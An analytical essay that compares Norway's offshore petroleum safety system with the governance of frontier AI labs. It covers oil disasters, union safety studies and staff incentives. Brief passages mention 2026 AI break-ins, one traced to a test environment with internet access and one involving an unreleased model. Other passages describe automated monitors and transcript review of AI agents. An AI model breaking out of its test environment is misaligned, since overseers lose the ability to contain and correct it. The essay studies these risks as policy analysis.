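On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a British platform north-east of Aberdeen. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. The fire then broke a pipeline from a neighbouring platform. Sylvester-Evans (1990) describes a fireball more than 150 metres across. By morning only one module was still standing. The disaster killed 165 people from the platform and two members of a rescue boat's crew.

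Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. He recommended requiring the operator of every installation to submit a safety case, and moving offshore safety from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator. The government did both. In Britain, the regulator must accept the safety case before an installation can operate, whereas Havtil consents to an activity without approving the company's documents. Otherwise the systems have a lot in common, since both make the company analyse its own risks and show that it can manage them.

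Norway and Britain have similar kinds of offshore safety rules, but Norway gives workers more power. Comparing the two countries could therefore provide a rough test of what that power adds. But neither has had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, so the absence of disasters does not favour one system over the other.

### Deepwater Horizon and the American commission

On 20 April 2010 BP lost control of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Gas exploded on the *Deepwater Horizon*, the rig drilling the well, and killed 11 people. More than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea.

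President Obama appointed a commission to find out why. Its chapter on the industry, *Changing Business as Usual*, describes how people who did not fully understand the risks made a series of decisions that saved BP and its contractors time and money. The cement that the contractor Halliburton prepared for the well had repeatedly failed tests in Halliburton's own laboratory. American regulation was mostly prescriptive, but its detailed rules offered little protection here because they included no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or for the pressure test that should have revealed the leak.

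The regulator had tried for years to make companies run complete safety management systems. The American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the industry's technical standards and was its main lobby group, opposed this. The regulator did not impose the requirement until September 2010, almost two decades after Britain introduced its safety case.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) recommended a safety case approach similar to the North Sea's, in which companies assess and manage the risks of each operation. It proposed keeping detailed rules alongside this approach and strengthening them to be at least as strict as those in other oil-producing countries. It also called for public data on near misses, legal protection for whistleblowers and an independent safety agency.

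The last of these followed from the commission's finding that the old regulator's other jobs, including leasing the seabed and collecting the revenue, had weakened its safety work. Norway made a similar separation in 2004 but partly reversed it in 2023.

There is some evidence that workers on the *Deepwater Horizon* were reluctant to speak up. Transocean, the rig's owner, commissioned a survey of its staff a few weeks before the explosion. About 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Reviewers nevertheless judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. An elected delegate with legal protection might have made reporting easier, but nobody can know whether the delegate would have recognised the danger in time.

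### How much safer European waters were

The commission compared deaths per hour worked, using data from three organisations. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* (2011) works out the differences.

| Source of the data | Years | Places compared | Higher death rate on the American side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drilling contractors' association** | 2004–2009 | United States and Europe | 5 times |
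| **Oil and gas producers' association** | 2004–2009 | North America and Europe | Nearly 4 times |
| **International Regulators' Forum** | 2007–2009 | United States and Europe | 8 times |

The commission attributed the difference to culture and regulation. It argued that the nature of the work could not explain a difference this large, because many of the same companies operated on both sides of the Atlantic.

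That is plausible, but the regulators' data combine Norway with Britain and the Netherlands as "Europe." A low European rate cannot show that Norway's forums or safety delegates work, because it also includes countries without them.

The Gulf also has more and smaller installations than the North Sea. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, workers there transfer between boats, helicopters and platforms many times more often, and boat traffic is heavier. Each transfer carries a risk of injury, regardless of the safety rules in force.

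The death counts are also small enough for chance to distort the comparison. Suppose that two countries are equally safe and that each can expect three deaths over three years. If deaths occur independently (a Poisson distribution, as in Havtil's tests), there is about a 7% chance that one country will record at most one death and the other at least five. Chance could easily explain why the transatlantic difference is fourfold in one source and eightfold in another, but it probably does not explain the whole difference, which also appears in two data sets covering six years.

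Later American figures show how much an evaluation of the reforms depends on the choice of years. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) reports an average of one offshore death a year from 2014 to 2018, then six in 2019 and six in 2020, two of them not work-related. The reforms would have looked like a great success in 2018, but two years later an evaluator might have doubted that they had worked at all.

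The figures for hours worked and injuries are also uncertain. American regulators received inconsistent or incomplete reports of hours worked before 2010, so older rates based on those reports are unreliable. The presidential commission found that the United States had the highest reported death rate among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate. It suspected that companies were underreporting injuries.

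Counts of more serious incidents are also hard to compare, because countries define them differently. The United States recorded four losses of well control in 2021, while Norway recorded 15 incidents in 2025. Nearly all of Norway's were mild, so the lower American count does not show that American wells are safer.

### Why a clean record can mislead

Even accurate death rates would be a poor measure of disaster risk. BP reportedly had an excellent safety record in the Gulf before 2010. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that BP, Transocean and the regulators had judged offshore safety largely by ordinary injuries and deaths, such as those from falls and dropped objects. According to Insurance Journal (2012), the board thought they should have looked at how promptly companies checked safety equipment and how well crews responded when a well began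 to flow.

A long period without a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If major accidents happen at random, once every 20 years on average, the chance of none in 35 years is e^(−35/20), or about 17%. If the average is once every 12 years, the chance is still about 5%. Norway's record since 1990 is consistent with a very low risk, but it would not be extraordinary in a country that could expect two or three major accidents over that period.

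The United States had a similar experience, going about 20 years without a disaster between a 1989 accident that killed seven people on a Gulf platform and the *Deepwater Horizon* in 2010. Supporters of the American system could have pointed to its record then, too. A commenter on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy made this point after the 2010 disaster, arguing that which country can claim the better system depends partly on timing.

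Norway's record also depends on which accidents are counted. RNNP's definition covers accidents on the facilities themselves, but Havtil also lists a 1997 helicopter crash that killed 12 people on their way to the Norne field, a danger offshore workers face as part of the job.

### The blowout under Snorre A

Two incidents in the North Sea show how close Norway came to losing its good record. Both involved Statoil, as Equinor was then called.

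On 28 November 2004, workers on the Snorre A platform were pulling pipe out of a damaged well to prepare for drilling a new branch from it. This sucked gas up from the reservoir. The gas escaped through a worn section of casing, the steel lining of the well, and came out of the seabed, according to Statoil's internal inquiry (2005).

*Blowout on Snorre A*, Lindberg's history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, describes the night that followed. Workers saw the sea "boiling" with gas beneath them. At one point the gas on the platform reached 60% of the concentration at which it could explode. Helicopters took most of the 216 people ashore or to other platforms.

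The crew had shut down the main power to avoid igniting the gas, but they needed it to pump heavy mud into the well and force the gas back. The platform's manager, Dag Lygre, decided to restart the generators. By half past one in the morning only 35 people remained. The gas in the water kept supply ships away, so the crew mixed the mud themselves. They stopped the blowout at about 10:20, with their tanks almost empty.

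Havtil's investigators found 28 breaches of the regulations. Seven had occurred on the platform and 21 on land, during planning, and the earliest was more than a year old. Statoil's staff had ignored the company's own procedures, assessed the risks poorly and planned the work without the barriers the rules require. The investigators praised the crew but concluded that "only chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented a major accident.

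Prosecutors fined Statoil 80 million kroner, then the largest fine a Norwegian company had received. The fine equaled about one day's profit after tax. Terje Nustad, who led the offshore union OFS, said a fine would need to equal a year's profit to have any effect.

Anders Lothe, the platform's chief safety delegate, said afterwards that its successive owners had run it very hard with too little maintenance. His comment suggests that employees knew about weaknesses that managers had tolerated. It doesn't show whether delegates had tried to get them fixed, or what answer they got.

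### The same faults at Gullfaks C

A year after the Snorre A blowout, Statoil traced it to weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes (*Snorre A blowout causes analysed*, 2005). A senior executive said the important thing now was to learn from it.

On 19 May 2010, a month after the *Deepwater Horizon* exploded, Statoil lost control of a well on the Gullfaks C platform. According to Meland's detailed account in *Code red*, the well had given trouble since 2009. That December, gas entered it, and part of the equipment for sealing it in an emergency turned out to be defective. Statoil later switched to a more advanced drilling method, in which its staff had too little competence.

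Pressure built up outside the casing for more than a week in May, and nobody recognised what it meant. Production staff had measured pressures around the well but had not told the drilling team what they found. When the casing gave way, the mud holding back the gas drained into the rock, and gas flowed onto the platform. The company evacuated 89 people while 140 stayed, and making the well safe took almost two months.

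Statoil's own investigators thought the risk of a major accident had been relatively low, but Havtil again concluded that only chance had prevented one. It found 40 breaches and said that Statoil had not learned enough from Snorre A. According to Meland, Havtil was criticized for not starting its own investigation until Statoil had delivered a report in November, six months after the incident.

Havtil then ordered the company to have researchers examine the deeper causes. The researchers blamed factors including Statoil's 2007 merger with Norsk Hydro's oil division, which had disrupted communication and cooperation, and staffing changes that had weakened management.

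Statoil (2010) announced a project in which managers and employee representatives would work together on the underlying causes. Navingo Career's *PSA Norway Outlines Extensive Order for Statoil* reports that Havtil, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, followed the work closely through 2011 and 2012 and declared that Statoil had complied with the order. But after the *Songa Endurance* incident of 2016, Havtil found largely the same breaches as in 2004 and 2010.

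These cases are evidence that cooperation is not enough. Statoil had elected delegates, strong unions and a regulator that talked to it constantly. Employee representatives also took part in the follow-up after Gullfaks C. But most of the breaches at Snorre A occurred in offices on land, long before the crew started work. A delegate on the platform can halt a job that looks dangerous, but may have no way of knowing that an engineer on land skipped a risk assessment months earlier. Preventing that kind of failure requires employees to take part in the planning and someone with technical knowledge to check the plan.

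Dialogue also depends on what the company tells the regulator. After Gullfaks C, Statoil acknowledged that it could have been clearer with Havtil about the condition of its wells (Chesshyre's *Statoil admits 'dialogue' doubts over Gullfaks C near miss* quotes the executive responsible). The Auditor General later found the same weakness in Havtil's supervision of other facilities.

A country that reports its near misses openly can look more dangerous than one that does not. Norwegian investigators published what went wrong and compared incidents, which is how outsiders know that the faults recurred. In Britain, by contrast, an incident "eerily similar" to Macondo happened four months before that disaster but took eight months to become public, according to Fitzsimmons in *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*.

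### Unions in American coal mines

Comparing workplaces in the same country avoids many of the problems of comparing countries, because the law and the regulator are the same. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013) compares union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States. Union mines had health and safety committees that inspected the mine, accompanied government inspectors and trained workers. Under the main union's agreement with employers, the committees could also shut down dangerous sections, a power much like that of a Norwegian safety delegate.

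Morantz collected quarterly data on 2,645 mines from 1993 to 2010. The statistical model estimates how many injuries to expect in a mine, given the hours worked there and whether it had a union:

Expected injuries = hours worked × exp(*b* × union + other factors)

"Union" is 1 for a union mine and 0 for any other, so exp(*b*) is the ratio of injuries in union mines to injuries in non-union mines, after adjusting for the other factors. These include the mine's size, age, productivity, district, and previous injuries and penalties. A ratio of 0.8 would mean 20% fewer injuries in union mines.

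| Outcome | Ratio | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 0.346 | About 65% fewer |
| **Traumatic injuries** | 0.765 | About 24% fewer |
| **All injuries** | 1.148 | About 15% more |
| **Non-traumatic injuries** | 1.351 | About 35% more |

The estimates are uncertain, especially for deaths, because there were only 353 across all the mines. The 95% ranges are 29% to 83% fewer deaths and 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries.

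Union mines thus had fewer deaths but more reported injuries. Morantz attributes this to some injuries being easier to hide than others. Companies can hardly conceal a death or an amputation, but a worker with a sore back may decide not to report it, particularly if the boss might retaliate. Union miners probably reported more of their minor injuries. Someone who looked only at total injuries would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous.

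### What might be wrong with the result

Mines did not unionise at random, so the estimate may be biased. If miners are more likely to organise where the work is dangerous, as most researchers think, the true benefit is larger than the estimate. But if the employers who spend the least on safety are also the best at keeping unions out, union mines would look safer partly because their owners spend more on safety. Morantz knew of no research confirming this second possibility.

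Following mines that gained or lost a union could avoid part of the problem. But only about 6% of mines changed status, and more than half of those went through a major disruption, such as a change of owner or a collapse in production, at around the same time. Morantz therefore gave that comparison little weight. She also had no data on the age, experience or pay of each mine's workers. National surveys suggest that union miners were older, but the age difference did not fit the pattern of injuries well.

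The benefit was clearest in large mines, possibly because small ones had too few people to run an active committee. For traumatic injuries, it was small and statistically insignificant before 1999, then rose to over 30%. For deaths, it was no longer statistically significant after 2004, when only 65 union mines remained in the data.

Earlier studies of coal mines in the 1970s and early 1980s generally reported either more injuries in union mines or no difference. One examined 213 mines in a single year. Another, for the US National Research Council, found fewer deaths in union mines, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for mine size. Strikes were also frequent in the 1970s, and unions and managers may have been too hostile to each other to cooperate on safety.

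Results from other industries are no more encouraging. Morantz reviewed studies of unions and safety in British and American manufacturing, American construction, forest-product mills in British Columbia and public employers in New Jersey. Most did not find significantly fewer accidents where workers had a union.

These null results should lower confidence in the coal study, but they are hard to interpret. A safety committee that prevents some accidents and persuades workers to report the rest could leave the official total unchanged. Studies that cannot separate unreported injuries from prevented ones may therefore miss a real benefit, though it is equally possible that there was none. Research based on deaths avoids the reporting problem but needs a very dangerous industry or a very large sample to detect an effect.

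### Union strength or consensus?

The coal study is relevant to an argument by the historian Helge Ryggvik, who attributes Norway's offshore safety more to the strength of the unions than to consensus between the parties. On this view, companies cooperate because unions can penalize them for refusing, and a forum does little for employees who have no power outside it.

The history gives this view some support. Phillips accepted delegates on Ekofisk under government orders, and the workers' union won its seat on the Halden committee by protesting. American miners also seem to have benefited from unions without much consensus with their employers. But Norwegian workers owed their rights to a Labour government and an act of parliament as well as to their own strength, so the effects of power and law are hard to separate.

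When oil prices fell after 2014, cooperation with the unions suffered and safety got worse, although both forums continued to meet. Ryggvik's argument would predict this, but the period is not a good test of it because cheaper oil can also directly reduce maintenance and staffing. That would have threatened safety even if the unions had been as strong as before.

Others give more credit to regulation. Gro Brækken, who led the Norwegian oil industry's association, said that function-based rules allow continuous development while making each company's responsibility clear, and had "no doubt" that this contributed to safety. Employers have an interest in rules that let them choose their methods, but the American experience with cementing supports Brækken's point about the limits of fixed requirements.

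Norway's other advantages may explain part of the record. *Designing Regulatory Governance Models for Managing Hydrocarbon Resources* (Pereira, Wifa and Moses, 2020) is about how countries manage oil, not about safety, but many of the conditions it describes would help with both. Before it found oil, Norway had strong legal institutions, good engineering schools, experience of building ships and dams, and a well-organised workforce. The first rigs came from the Gulf of Mexico and quickly proved unsuited to North Sea weather, so companies needed better ones.

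Wealth and technology are less convincing explanations for the difference between Europe and the United States, because the United States is also rich and many of the same companies work on both sides of the Atlantic with access to the same equipment. Wealth and technology could explain much more of the improvement within Norway since 1980, as companies everywhere were replacing old designs during that period.

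The explanations may also depend on each other. The research project on Norway, Britain and the United States that the Norwegian government summarised found that function-based rules need high trust and a regulator that can guide companies through dialogue. Detailed rules suit countries where the parties settle conflicts through the law. If so, a country that copied Norway's flexible rules without strong unions or a trusted regulator might end up worse off than before.

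### The evidence for each part of the model

Two major inquiries, Cullen's and the American commission's, supported goal-based rules, and countries that use them have lower death rates, but this evidence doesn't isolate the rules' effect. The commission also wanted detailed requirements for known dangers, and the Snorre A blowout shows why a regulator needs to check the plans a company makes under flexible rules.

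The case for elected delegates is stronger, because the coal study compares workplaces under the same law and finds a large difference in deaths. The study supports inspections, training, union backing and the power to stop work as a package. It does not show how much the stop-work right contributes on its own, or whether a delegate without a strong union would achieve anything. It also concerns dangers to the workers themselves, who have a strong reason to look for them.

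Pooling data on near misses makes sense because the *Deepwater Horizon* accident showed that ordinary injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. That does not prove that better data prevents disasters. At Statoil, investigators identified the same weaknesses three times, and the company still had not corrected them everywhere.

The three-party forums have the least evidence behind them. The comparative research found them valuable, and the joint group of 2026, which was hardly independent, still supported the system. No country has introduced such forums in only some regions or industries in a way that would let researchers measure their effect. It is reasonable to believe that the forums make rules more practical and keep problems on the agenda, but the accident record neither confirms nor refutes this.

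## Where an AI lab differs from an oil platform

The most serious objection to copying Norway's model is that most of the people a frontier AI model could harm will never enter the lab that built it, whereas the American miners on union safety committees inspected the tunnels they worked in. AI labs also differ from oil companies in what their staff gain from growth, how well anyone understands the danger, how much power the state has over them, and how much of the work people still do. The speed of AI, perhaps the most obvious difference, weakens the comparison less than it seems to.

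### Who is at risk

All 123 people who died in the *Alexander L. Kielland* disaster were aboard the rig. On a platform, the people who elect a safety delegate are mostly the people an accident would kill, and the delegate is one of them. Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026) gives Anthropic's workforce as roughly 5,300, which is fewer than one in a million of the people alive.

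Two discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good, raise the worry that unions might put their members' interests ahead of the public's. In *Unions for AI safety?*, one participant points out that workers often act to protect themselves, but much less often over problems such as air pollution. A participant in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* compares AI staff with fossil fuel workers and police officers, whose unions sometimes want things that are bad for everyone else. A union at an AI lab might likewise want the company to sell its models as aggressively as possible. These are opinions rather than research, but Norway's offshore unions do support continued oil production.

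Lab employees would also be victims of the worst AI outcomes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Precautions that protect staff can also protect outsiders. An offshore blowout endangers the crew before the oil reaches the coast, so a union that presses for better well control also helps prevent spills.

The union drive at Google DeepMind is better evidence that employees don't organise only to protect themselves, because its main demands concern people far from the office, such as civilians in war zones. But the drive depends on conscience, and colleagues may disagree about which outsiders matter most. Some worry about war, others about extinction, and few may think about a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot all night. An offshore crew doesn't need to settle such disagreements to want the gas valves to close,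 because the crew's own safety depends on it.

### What employees stand to gain

A Norwegian delegate who halts work earns the same wage however much production the company loses. Many AI lab employees own shares or options, so a delay can cost them money. Steinhorn gives stock options as one reason unions are rare in technology companies, and traces the practice to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s.

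Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates that, at that price, the shares behind staff options and stock awards were worth an average of $43.9 million per employee. A typical employee has much less, because the calculation leaves out tax and the cost of exercising options, and early employees usually hold far more than recent ones.

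If delaying a release lowered the share price by 5%, an employee with the average holding would lose about $2.2 million on paper. For an employee who valued their own life at $20 million and cared about nobody else, the delay would be worth the money only if it cut their own chance of dying by at least 11 percentage points (2.2 ÷ 20). But with eight billion people in the world, cutting the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Real employees are not that selfish, but the example shows why sharing a risk with the public does not give them the same reasons to reduce it.

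In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to get their chief executive reinstated. The board, which answered to a non-profit mission rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days.

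The employees had money at stake because they were in the middle of selling shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) judged that deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that one of the investment firms had helped draft the letter. But money may not have been the main motive. The board had not explained the dismissal clearly, and employees could reasonably fear that their company was about to collapse. The board also had not presented the dismissal as a dispute over safety, so the letter was not a vote against safety. It does show that nearly a whole workforce can unite within three days to defeat the body responsible for restraining the company.

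In 2026, though, staff mostly pushed for regulation and more caution. Little of this pressure threatened the value of anyone's shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July petition, and the political donation that OpenAI's staff opposed was the company president's own money. Nobody has yet tested whether most employees would support a halt that cost each of them millions.

Selling shares can also make employees more independent, because someone with a few million dollars in the bank can afford to object or resign. By August 2026 OpenAI had bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). That followed sales of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic staff sold less stock than investors had reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because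 some expected a better price after the company went public. Staff who kept their shares had more to lose from a delay.

A participant in *Unions for AI safety?* argued that the main question is whether a company that has to bargain with its staff is more cautious than one that does not, and that it matters much less whether staff are more cautious than managers. Bargaining could help by forcing managers to explain their plans to people who understand them. But it restrains a company only if staff and managers want different things, and owning shares gives them a large common interest.

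### Reading a gauge and judging a model

Drillers understand how a blowout begins. Oil and gas deep underground are under pressure, and the crew holds them back with a column of heavy mud. The pressure at the bottom of the mud depends on its density (ρ), gravity (g) and the depth of the well (h):

P = ρ × g × h

In a hypothetical well 3,000 metres deep, mud weighing 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre exerts a pressure at the bottom of 1,500 × 9.81 × 3,000, or about 44 million pascals (440 bar). That is enough to hold back a reservoir at 420 bar. If gas dilutes the mud to 1,400 kilograms per cubic metre, the pressure falls to about 410 bar and more gas flows in. Mud that is too heavy can crack the rock and drain away. The crew can measure all this, and an inspector can check the calculation.

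No formula of this kind connects how a company trains a model with what the model will later do. Even people who have seen the same evidence disagree about what it means. The non-profit evaluator METR studied internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks in 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was probably much of the reason. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the findings. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, and warned that the improvement might be limited to well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than messy ones.

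Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's own early warning threshold, and they could not settle the question by reading a gauge, as Havtil and an oil company can when they disagree about the pressure in a well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report more sharply,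 finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey was too small and too vague to reveal much about the overall risk.

However, Norwegian rules already require caution where knowledge is poor. A good understanding of physics did not prevent the blowout at Snorre A, which began with bad planning. Some of the AI break-ins of 2026 had similarly ordinary causes, such as a test environment that had internet access by mistake. A delegate or an auditor can find mistakes like that without a theory of how models behave.

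It is much harder to judge whether an AI model that has passed its tests is safe than whether an oil platform is, and experience may not help as much as it does offshore. Gas behaves the same way now as it did in 1980, so a leak on one platform is a useful warning for another decades later. Last year's AI incidents may involve a model that the company has since replaced with one that fails differently.

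### What the state controls

The Norwegian state decides who may produce oil, and companies cannot move the deposits abroad to escape its rules. Companies need a licence for each area, and irresponsible conduct under one licence can count against them when they apply for another. The state also owns 67% of Equinor, holds direct stakes in many fields and taxes profits from production at 78%.

Norway's petroleum tax makes safety cheaper for oil companies because they can deduct their costs. A company that spends 100 million kroner on a safety measure bears only about 22 million of it after tax. A profitable AI lab taxed at the American federal rate of 21% would bear about $79 million of every $100 million it spent.

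State ownership probably matters least for safety. The state controlled Statoil at the time of the Snorre A and Gullfaks C incidents, and an owner that earns money from production has a reason to avoid halting it. Licensing gives the state more leverage than ownership does, because a company that wants Norwegian oil has to accept Norwegian conditions.

AI labs could move their headquarters and many of their researchers to a more lenient country, but they would still need customers. The EU's AI Act covers them wherever they are based if they sell in Europe, and giving up that market would be expensive for a large lab. Control over market access is therefore a fairly good substitute for a licence, but it takes effect late, because a lab can train a model and use it internally for months before selling it. The model involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased.

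Computing power is more like an oil field. The largest data centres cannot move, and most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including Nvidia, which designs them, TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the most advanced machines for making them. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. A government that controls the supply of chips, or permits for the largest data centres, could impose safety conditions at an earlier stage than the EU can.

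But the governments with this power are mainly the United States and a few of its allies, not California or the EU as a whole. Chan and Huamani point out that Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Compliance would also be hard to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes training runs as far easier to hide than missile silos, partly because the equipment has many other uses.

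Because of international competition, an AI lab has more to lose by stopping than an oil company does. Oil that Equinor leaves in the ground this month will still be there next month, whereas a lab that stops may lose its lead to a rival, possibly in another country. Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab alone would mainly change who was in front. A meaningful pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and show one another that they had stopped. This argument is convenient for a company that would rather not stop first, but it is a strong argument against long pauses by a single lab.

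Lost time is a weak argument against short halts. Havtil ruled on the helicopter halts in a week, and a lab that stops for a week loses about 2% of a year's work. Much of the Norwegian model also requires no halt. A lab can hold elections for delegates and report its near misses while it continues to develop models.

### When AI does most of the work

A Norwegian safety delegate's area has to be small enough for one person to keep track of. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

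By May, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase. In September, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee it. The Chinese journalist 吕 (2026) summarises the first figures in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In the work Claude leads, people set a broad goal, supervise and make the final decisions, while Claude does most of the steps in between. None of the work measured was fully autonomous.

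Around 30,000 agents were running at any moment. They made over a billion decisions in August, and automated monitors blocked about 0.002% of them, or about 20,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. Further filtering left about 50 a week for human reviewers, or one in 2,000.

The Norwegian system relies on workers seeing what goes wrong. An engineer who reads only a fraction of the work agents do will overlook many near misses and cannot report them. In research by Anthropic, some employees worried that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. The company has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, so it may later have fewer people with the experience to question what an agent has done.

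On the other hand, automated checks can catch problems that people miss. Anthropic found that an automated review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Offshore crews also rely on automatic gas detectors, and some platforms normally have no crew. But gas detectors play no part in designing the pipes they monitor, whereas when Claude models write the code, review it and judge whether the task went well, they may all miss the same problems.

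Automation may also weaken employees' bargaining power. AI companies may be unable to withstand a strike now, as Sofia Liguori argues, but they will be better able to do so if AI agents can maintain their systems. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that sharply reduced one kind of error, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

So far, the best researchers have kept their power because their judgement is hard to replace. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, and its best model suggested a better next step in 64% of them. In another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, which makes both results less certain.

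An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such researchers. That gives a few people great influence, but they do not represent the rest of the staff. They could lose that influence quickly if models learn to make good choices themselves.

### Rules take years and models take months

AI models can change a great deal in the time it takes to change an offshore safety rule. Changing Norway's rule on accommodation ships would take at least two and a half years. In the two years to early 2026, the length of the software tasks that Anthropic's models could complete about half the time grew from four minutes to 12 hours, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Norway's current technical safety standard dates from 2020, and a standard for testing AI models from that year would predate ChatGPT.

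Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes AI as advancing faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating and governing it. Outside reviewers struggle to keep up even when they do not have to wait for a law. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it assessed. A forum that met in February and again in August would have missed nearly all of the rise in the share of research that Claude led.

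Writing rules is the slowest part of the Norwegian system, but the other parts can act without waiting for new rules. Delegates can halt work, companies can report incidents and Havtil can issue orders under existing rules, which Havtil could apply to AI without rewriting them. Similarly, a rule requiring labs to keep agents inside their test environments would not need rewriting for every new model. But the tests of whether labs comply would need frequent updates, which experts would have to make much faster than Norway updates its industry standards.

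A regulator can also influence the pace. If labs needed consent before a release, as oil companies do before they start using a platform, they would not have full control of the timetable.

### Which differences do the most damage

| Rank | Difference | Parts of the Norwegian model it weakens most |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Most people at risk are outside the lab | Stop-work right, delegates' role, employees' seats in the forums |
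| **2** | The hazard is poorly understood | Goal-based rules, incident data |
| **3** | AI does a growing share of the work | Delegates, incident reports, union strength |
| **4** | The state has less leverage, and labs compete across borders | Enforcement, long halts |
| **5** | Staff own valuable shares | Independence of delegates and unions |
| **6** | Models change faster than rules | Forums, industry standards |

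The most serious difference is that an oil platform's workers are themselves at risk from an accident, while an AI lab's work could mainly endanger people outside the lab. A lab would need a stop-work right that also covered danger to the public, and employees would have to use it mainly on behalf of strangers. Better research or a stronger regulator would not remove this difference.

Poor understanding of the hazard affects almost everything, including when a halt is justified. It ranks second because knowledge can improve and many failures have ordinary causes that people can already find.

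Automation could become the most important difference within a few years. If AI agents did nearly all the research, a lab would have few employees left to elect a delegate, notice a near miss or threaten to strike.

The state's weaker position is partly a political choice. Governments could use their control over market access and chip supply more forcefully than they do, although no single country can stop its rivals' labs. Employees' shareholdings are a less important difference because they affect what employees want rather than what they know or can do. An engineer with $10 million in stock can still recognise a failed test and report it, and some employees have spoken out despite what they stood to lose.
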